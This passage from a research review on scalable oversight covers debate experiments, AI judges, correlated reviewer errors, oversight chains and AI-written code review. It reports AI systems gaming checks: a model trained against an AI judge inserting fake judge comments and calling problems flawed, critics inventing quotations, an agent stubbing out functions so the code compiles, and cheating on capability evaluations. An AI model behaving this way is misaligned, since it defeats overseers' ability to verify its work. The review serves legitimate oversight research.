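| Debate, then a vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

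Only the improvements from debate alone and from the two kinds of vote were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Consultancy brought no gain, and neither form of discussion clearly added to the gain from debate. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate appears to carry over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6 to 58.4 percent could easily be due to chance.

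An accuracy of 57.6 percent is low when guessing between two statements would give 50 percent. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would have been right about 9 percent of the time. The debate group also started well below 50 percent, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Afterwards the two groups were nine percentage points apart, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

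A larger set of judges gives better evidence that debate helped. When Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with the people who read a debate before discussing it with others, 61.3 percent were right after the debate, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 27.6 percent of the total. A manager who acted only on such verdicts would settle about 28 of every 100 questions and get about 7 of those wrong.

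Weighted voting gave the best result, 65.3 percent, but more than a third of the groups were still wrong. The figures are consistent with 72 groups, of which 47 were right with weighted votes and 45 with equal votes, so the two methods performed similarly. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, so it would help less if a debater found an argument that misled most people in the same way.

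### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also had AI models, which they describe as weaker than the debater, judge the debates. The table shows results for six models that were given no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
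| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate changed the human judges' accuracy more reliably than the AI judges', but most of the AI judges were far more accurate than the people both before and after the debates. GPT-5.2 answered 85 percent of the questions correctly without a debate. The models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information. These questions are therefore a poor test of whether weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones.

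To make the comparison with people fairer, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. The AI judges' accuracy then also started close to 50 percent. Debate raised accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8 to 60.9 percent for GPT-4o, but it did little for the other leading models. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent, and with a false one it fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if they met strong reasons, so the results may partly measure how each model dealt with conflicting instructions.

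Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. In panels of copies that didn't have to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 percent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. This difference between same-model and mixed panels fits the worry about correlated errors, but the researchers also gave the mixed panels different personalities, so they can't say which kind of variety helped.

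Rahman and colleagues found a larger benefit from giving AI judges personalities. After debates about their COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent for AI judges without a personality and 70.1 percent for people.

### Known answers, short tasks and assigned sides

All of these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to score the judges. Nobody has a known answer for the manager's legal strategy, or for much of the work people most want a more capable agent to do. Anyone who uses debate for such work is assuming that it works about as well without a known answer. The answer keys may also contain mistakes. Carro and colleagues, for example, wrote their own statements and did not have specialists verify them.

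*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) offers a way to measure a system's accuracy without a complete answer key. Suppose an AI system chooses between four possible diagnoses, each from a different branch of medicine. For every case, the researchers pick one of the four at random and ask a specialist in that branch whether it is correct. When the specialist rules it out, only a wrong answer from the system can match it, and on average a third of the wrong answers will. If the system chose the ruled-out diagnosis in 10 percent of such cases, it was wrong in about 30 percent of them.

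At that level of accuracy, the method needs nearly four times as many cases as a complete answer key would to reach the same precision. It also works only when the possible answers are known in advance and the specialists are reliable about their own branch. Because it estimates how often the system is right, it can't be used to determine whether a particular patient's diagnosis is correct.

The tasks in these experiments are also much shorter than the work people give to agents. A debate in the 2026 study is at most 600 words long, and a session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard because the subject is unfamiliar, not because the answer takes many steps of reasoning. According to the theorems on debate, an opponent can narrow a long dispute down to one checkable point, but asking judges to choose between two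 statements about supersonic aircraft hardly tests this.

Finally, the researchers assigned each debater a side, so one debater always defended the truth. Without assigned sides, if two copies of a model made the same mistake about the supplier's contract, neither would have reason to argue for the correct reading, and the manager might never hear it.

Assigning sides to debaters may also make false answers less convincing. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 paper by Carro, Mester and colleagues, found that models are more persuasive when they defend a position they already hold. An agent that has made an honest mistake believes its wrong answer, so it may be more persuasive than a debater assigned to defend that answer. The paper also found that models tended to prefer the side that matched the judge's views over the side that matched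 their own. If the manager already wanted to settle, two debaters free to choose their sides might both argue for settling.

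## Experiments in which weaker AI models judge stronger ones

Human judges are slow and expensive, which keeps experiments small, so many researchers use weak AI models instead. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran language models (LLMs) about five million times to compare forms of oversight on nine sets of questions. Researchers can also widen the capability gap between debaters and judge by choosing a weaker judge, which is hard to do with people.

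Using a weak model in place of a person assumes that it makes much the same mistakes as a person. There is some reason to doubt this, because a small model has usually learned from much the same text as a large one, so the two may share blind spots that a person doesn't have. The 2024 researchers also suspected that training had made their judges better at answering questions than at weighing debates. However, AI companies may use an older model to grade a newer one during training, and in that case the weak model is the actual judge rather than a stand-in for a person.

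In the 2024 experiments, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a harder test. Most judges did better with debate when only the debaters could read the source article, but debate brought little or no benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

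Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the stronger model choose which side to argue. Judges believed a lone consultant about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat less likely to accept a right one.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate only sometimes helps a judge who can see the whole task. It uses 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Software can mark the answers to both.

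A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. The same model, in the role of critic, wrote whether it agreed and why. Nobody assigned sides, so the critic could endorse a good answer. The proposer and critic could then each add a rebuttal, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison case, the judge read only what the proposer wrote.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70 percent but its macro-F1 is 41. The table shows how often each model solved the tasks by itself and how many points the critic added to the judge's score.

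| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model alone | Judge alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

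The gains of 14 points or more are statistically significant and the other two results are not. The size of the gain depends on the instructions to the judge. With simpler instructions, the gain for the largest Qwen model fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mainly because those instructions improved the judge's performance without a critic.

In the three successful pairings, the rate of false acceptance fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judges rejected right answers about as often as before. This is a better result than in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where people rejected many more right answers after a debate than after hearing a consultant. The results may differ because Rahman and colleagues' debates always included an opponent of the right answer, while this critic could agree with it.

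The size of the capability gap doesn't explain which pairings benefited. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 percentage points fewer puzzles than the model it judged and still gained a lot from the critic, while gpt-oss-20B was only about 9 points behind and gained almost nothing. The tasks differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is evidence against the idea that a wide gap by itself makes oversight fail.

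Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true of all the stronger models, including those whose criticism didn't help. In the successful pairings, the critic also checked answers better than the judge did without the criticism. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic checked only about as well as the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain from the criticism.

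The other condition is that the judge must treat the critique as a claim to check. If the critic says that a program fails when its input is an empty list, the judge can work through the program with that input, or it can merely note that the proposer and critic disagree and pick a side. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' written reasons to see which they had done. In the successful pairings, judges who had seen a full debate and reached the right verdict had verified the answer themselves in at least 91 percent of cases. Adding a critic seems to have made the weaker judges less careful. For gpt-oss-20B, the verification rate was 82 percent after consultancy but only 31 percent after debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67 to 53 percent.

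The evidence for these conditions is weak because it comes from only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so it is unclear which one mattered, or whether both failures only reflect less capable models. The researchers call the rule a hypothesis and recommend that developers test the critic against the judge before relying on debate. That test requires a sample of work with known answers.

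Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals. Adding a second consultant did not make consultation work as well as debate, at least on the programming problems. The simplest useful arrangement therefore seems to be one answer, one independent critique and one judge.

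In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's. A developer who already trusts the critic could therefore use its verdicts directly. A judge is more useful when the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment didn't test that case, because the critics argued for positions they had chosen themselves.

### Oversight as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the abilities of the overseer and the model being overseen. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games out of 11. Their ratings of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They then had many pairs of models play four games that represent oversight, including debate,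 and estimated how skill in each role depends on general ability.

In the main debate experiment, on questions that test truthfulness, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that a capable judge need not do worse as debaters become more persuasive.

Engels and colleagues estimate that with a gap of 400 points between the overseer and the strongest system, oversight by debate succeeds 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a judge that picks a side at random. In the other three games, where random play almost never wins, the estimates were between 9 and 14 percent. Success generally fell as the gap grew.

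These percentages are extrapolated from fitted lines and already assume the best possible use of intermediate overseers. The ratings are also a rough measure of ability, since people may vote for a chatbot because they like its style. The researchers instructed the models to play an adversary, and models following that instruction may not resemble a system that has learned to evade oversight. The downward trend is probably more informative than the exact figures.

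### Mistakes that AI reviewers share

If one AI reviewer misses too many faults, adding a second can help, but how much depends on whether the two miss the same ones. If each misses 10 percent of the faults in a piece of code and their mistakes are independent, both miss a given fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. It compares the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong with the share that chance would produce:

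k = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Here, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If k is 0.5, the observed agreement is halfway between 0.82 and 1, or 0.91. The reviewers therefore disagree on 9 percent of the faults. Since they are equally good, each misses 4.5 percent that the other catches. Each misses 10 percent in total, so both miss the remaining 5.5 percent.

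One reviewer would miss 100 of 1,000 faults. Adding an equally accurate reviewer would reduce the number missed to 10 if their mistakes were independent, but only to 55 if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5. A much worse reviewer, who missed 55 percent of all faults, would also reduce it to 55 if the mistakes were independent (0.1 × 0.55 = 5.5 percent). A person who finds fewer faults than an AI reviewer may therefore be as useful as a second AI reviewer, provided she finds different ones.

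The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, but Goel and colleagues found that real models do share mistakes. They compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using a refined version of the measure that also checks whether two models choose the same wrong answer. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

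They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges graded answers to difficult questions without an answer key. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher grades, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

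Using a different developer's model as the reviewer may help, but it isn't enough to avoid this problem. The evidence is also limited to models available by early 2025 and to questions with fixed answers, rather than long pieces of work. Goel and colleagues point out that they found a correlation and did not show that similarity causes the favourable marks. To show causation, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do this.

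In all of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judge and the critic came from the same developer. The critic still helped in three of them, so a critic can be useful to a judge that is a related model. But the critic can't alert the judge to a fault that both of them miss.

### Training against an AI judge

A judge's mistakes matter more when its scores are used to train the system it judges. The system can then learn to raise its score by exploiting those mistakes instead of doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Training a system this way on an AI model's scores is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

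Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the share of favourable votes became the model's score. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques and earned a higher score as a critic when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used an answer key only for measurement, not for training.

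Without a critic, the score kept rising while accuracy first improved and then fell. The model learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Anyone watching only the score would have thought training was going well. Catalini and colleagues expect AI checking to produce this sort of false confidence.

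With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers used the answer key for training. The critic therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

The gain of two percentage points is modest, and the researchers put more weight on accuracy holding steady afterward. In training without a critic, a developer would have to stop at the right moment to get the best model, but with no answer key, it couldn't tell when that was.

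The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques became longer and longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, a debater trained against current judges will probably exploit them.

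Telling the critic to be honest made no difference to how it behaved after training. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and avoid misleading the judge, while another told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, both versions pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question, and they rarely conceded. When the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, training with the reward still taught it to solve the problems. They describe this as a fairly mild test, since an instruction is easier to remove than a goal that a model has learned.

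In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge usually accepted them. Letting the model answer the critique restored its accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. So rebuttals can help in training with a weak judge, even though they added nothing when Elasky and colleagues used debate only to mark finished answers.

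A separate test suggests why the critic used such tactics. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore be able to recognize a wrong solution but unable to convince a weak judge, perhaps because the judge's votes are too noisy or rarely change.

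Other experiments had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge as it learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the results may differ because Wells and colleagues used easier problems that their model could mostly solve from the start. Kenton and colleagues also report that Gould and colleagues (2026) simulated training by picking the best of several critiques, and found that having a critic helped but improving the critic added little.

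The positive result needs replication too. It rests on four runs with debate and three without, and the statistical comparison treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The capability gap was also fairly small. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself, so when a critique was unhelpful it could often work out the answer, which the manager couldn't do with a legal dispute.

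Making the exchange cooperative can reduce the incentive to mislead. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two strong models that disagreed on an expert-level question looked for the exact source of their disagreement, and either could then adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge reached the right answer 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent after a standard debate in which neither model could change its answer.

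The method assumes that both advisers are honest. In the researchers' model, the judge nearly always accepts an answer that the two advisers agree on, so its accuracy depends mostly on them and it provides little independent oversight. The method also starts from a disagreement between the advisers, and two models with the same blind spot may never disagree.

### Passing trust up a chain

If a weak judge can't supervise a very strong system directly, it might supervise a slightly stronger one, which could then supervise the next. Several proposals take this approach in the hope that no judge will have to supervise a system much more capable than itself. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one of them, recursive reward modelling, in which a model trained on people's preferences gives feedback to other models, and successively more capable versions help to train still stronger systems.

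Engels and colleagues worked out when such a chain should help. The chain succeeds only if every overseer does, so their probabilities of success multiply. For example, the total gap might be 800 Elo points, and the overseer's task might be easy enough to give it a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability. A single overseer bridging the whole gap would effectively be 400 points behind and succeed 9 percent of the time. With four links of 200 points each, every overseer would effectively be 200 points ahead and succeed 76 percent of the time, so the whole chain would succeed 0.76⁴ = 33 percent of the time. More links would lower the figure again, because each adds another chance of failure.

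The chain helps here only because, at equal ability, overseeing is easier than evading oversight. If the two were equally hard, a single overseer would succeed 1 percent of the time and the four-link chain about 0.3 percent. A chain can therefore help with tasks where checking is already easy, but it doesn't make checking easier. Even in the favourable example, the chain fails two times out of three.

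Chains may also have to work repeatedly as companies build new systems. Engels and colleagues note that if one failure means a permanent loss of control, even a small risk per generation adds up. If each generation has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of having no failures drops below one half after seven generations.

The calculation treats the links as independent, but they may not be. If the first overseer misses a flaw, the system it approves becomes the next overseer and may pass the flaw on. Shared blind spots make this more likely.

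Some evidence suggests that a stronger model can learn from a weaker one without copying all of its mistakes, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 percent to 82.5 percent, higher than their supervisors' 79.2 percent. They improved most when their mistakes differed from their supervisor's, so a chain of models in which each supervises the next should work better if the models are not too similar.

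However, the smaller models, though less capable in general, had been trained specifically on these tasks and began with higher accuracy than the models they supervised. The researchers also needed correct answers to train the smaller models. A chain that extends beyond human experts' abilities would have fewer such answers at each step, and it would be hard to tell which step had failed.

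## What happens when AI-written software must be reviewed

Programmers usually review one another's work before it goes into a product. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, and a colleague asks for any corrections and then approves or rejects it. AI agents now write much of this code, so the review records are the largest body of evidence on how people accept or reject agents' work outside the laboratory. Software also comes with automatic tests, which can do part of the checking without a reviewer.

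*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

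AI may not account for the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5 times at the level of use reached in April 2026.

### More code for each reviewer

The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers, which looked at about 19 percent of pull requests before the surge and about 84 percent by the end.

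The table shows how human review changed. The last two columns convert the percentages to counts, based on 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

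People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Someone can read a change carefully and find nothing to say, so these figures don't measure how closely people read what they approved.

Review of AI-written code was also slower. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a final decision. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The review time includes any hours when nobody was looking at the code, so the delay could reflect code that was harder to read or reviewers who were busier.

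Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across the company fell sooner because more and more changes skipped this kind of review.

### What a flat revert rate can show

Developers can revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if weaker review had let many more faults through. The share that developers merged stayed fairly stable, drifting down from 91 to 85 percent.

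The revert rate can stay the same even if AI reviewers miss more faults than the people they replace, because developers revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. Suppose that with human reviewers, 40 of every 1,000 merged changes contain a serious fault, and developers notice and revert 20 of them. If AI reviewers let 80 faulty changes through and developers notice only a quarter of them, there are still 20 reverts, but the number of unnoticed faults has tripled from 20 to 60.

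Developers may also repair a fault instead of undoing the change, especially if an AI agent can write the repair in minutes. In He and colleagues' estimates for April 2026, AI use raised bug fixes per developer by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported problems, so they can't say whether the extra fixes were for old faults or faults in the new code.

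They checked whether AI-written changes led to more repairs by the same author. A developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project within a week of submitting an AI-labelled change than within a week of submitting one without the label. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so most of the difference seems to come from AI users being busier. Pull requests with the AI label were less likely to be reverts, which means that developers seldom used AI to undo earlier work, not that AI-written work was less likely to need undoing.

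He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. That seems right. A better test would be for experienced engineers to count the faults in a random sample of merged changes from each row of the table. The company's results also may not be typical, because its unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects made it an unusually favourable place for AI.

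### Review in open-source projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) studied pull requests, or proposed code changes, written by agents in popular open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. It found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. People may have read some of these, because maintainers, who run the projects, can inspect a change without leaving a record. Where there was discussion, agents wrote 72 percent of the comments.

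*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a smaller decline in human review among projects that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI involvement, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. The clearest drop was for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The share of their pull requests that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30 percent by 2026.

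Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for the others. The paper presents this as possible evidence of reduced attention. However, the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.83 times as much code, so the rate would have fallen to about 35 percent even if reviewers had written as many comments as before. Each line gets less human attention, but this may be because there is more code to review, not because reviewers are making less effort.

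*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, among people working with AI, contributors with little ownership of a project's code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When people worked without AI, newcomers waited longer. The paper suggests that future research look at which tasks each group takes on, since newcomers who use AI may choose easier ones.

Experiments have shown that AI critiques can help people find bugs, but they don't necessarily make the number of pull requests manageable. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89 percent checked whether AI comments on the code were valid, which also takes time. Developers who used AI for review did not report that their difficulties with volume had gone away. The interviews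 suggest that people adopt AI review because they have a growing number of pull requests, so simply comparing users with non-users could make the tools look less helpful than they are.

### From writing code to releasing it

When a company is short of reviewers, it can approve code with less review or let it wait. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly approved code with less review, as Catalini and colleagues would expect when a measurability gap opens. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) may provide evidence of code being left to wait. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

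Adopting all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of lines of code to about 17 times its earlier level. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects each developer worked on by 50 percent, and releases (finished versions made available to users) by 30 percent.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which people have to turn code into finished software, for example by reviewing it and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. In a simplified version with one stage, where code C and human effort H count equally and both start at 1, output is

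(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI raises C to 2.8 and people do no more than before, output rises by 24 percent. Even if AI made the amount of code infinite, output would rise by only 26 percent. In this model, better coding agents help very little until people's part of the work also becomes faster or unnecessary.

The researchers inferred this human bottleneck from the pattern of results and did not measure how long code waited for review. Some developers may have used AI for experiments they never meant to release. The estimate for releases also leaves out developers who had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted the tools, and they made up most of the sample.

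More releases would not necessarily mean more useful software either. Demirer and colleagues also found that four large app marketplaces have had more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Tests in place of a reader

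Automatic tests are the most obvious response to the shortage of reviewers. A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the output with the expected result, which takes seconds whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

The most ambitious example so far is the port of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an AI model to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so his account is not independent.

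Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The resulting pull request added more than a million lines. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to finish.

Sumner instead relied on three kinds of automatic checking. Two other copies of the model reviewed each piece of code. They received only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to look for reasons the code was wrong. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a program, rejected code that broke the language's rules and at one point listed about 16,000 errors. Bun's existing test suite compared the new program's behaviour with about a million expected results. The tests were in a third language, so they worked on both versions.

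In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, the number had fallen to 23, and by the end of the 11 days every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Anthropic has used the new version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed" the change. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found signs of a version of Bun that was not yet generally released. This supports the claim that Anthropic was using the port, but it does not show how well the port works.

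The tests are good evidence that the new program does what the old one did in the situations they cover, but weaker evidence that it is free of faults. Sumner wanted to leave Zig because Bun kept having memory errors, such as using memory the program had already released. Bun's developers had run the same test suite on every change to the old version and still kept finding such errors, so a program could pass all the tests and contain the kind of fault the port was supposed to remove.

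The Rust compiler helps with this because it rejects many memory errors before the program can run. It works like a proof assistant for one narrow property. But it checks that property fully only in code that follows Rust's safety rules, and part of the port does not. In one of Sumner's examples, the compiler accepted new code that would have freed the same memory twice, and an AI reviewer caught the error. His examples show that the reviewers found real faults, but not how many they missed.

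An agent can also pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner told the model to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. He noticed, changed the instructions, and told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The tests might have exposed the stand-ins later, but only if they covered what the missing functions should do. Sumner did not read every line, but he spent most of the 11 days watching the process and correcting it when it went wrong.

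A port is also an unusually easy case, because the old program shows what the new one should do. The retail manager's database migration has the same advantage. A new feature has no earlier version to copy, so somebody has to decide what it should do and write tests for it. If the agent also writes those tests, it may build the same misunderstanding of the request into both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

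Tests can be unreliable even when researchers design them to measure AI systems. OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two well-known sets of programming problems, found flaws in both. A system's score on a flawed benchmark depends partly on the test writers' mistakes, because a test can be so strict that it rejects sound code or so loose that it accepts code that doesn't work.

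How evaluators score cheating can greatly change their estimate of what an AI system can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores cheating. An automatic check can establish that an attempt passed, but somebody still has to decide whether the way it passed counts as doing the task.

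### Checking whether people still understand the work

If people read less of the code and tests cover only part of what matters, a company's engineers may gradually lose track of what their own systems do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs. The paper proposes that independent auditors question AI companies' staff about work those staff have approved, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

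The auditors would need long-term access to the company's code, plans and records. They would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The work might consist of hundreds of pull requests, and the auditors would study it before telling the people responsible. They would then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody had time to catch up. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the staff would explain how the work was designed, how the code behaves, why they made the main decisions and what the results mean. The staff could use AI to find and display things but not to answer questions.

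For each important aspect, at least one person would have to give an adequate answer, but no single person would have to know everything. Staff would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does when nobody in the industry can. If staff failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could show they understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release anything. To encourage honesty, the company would not be allowed to punish individuals for a poor result.

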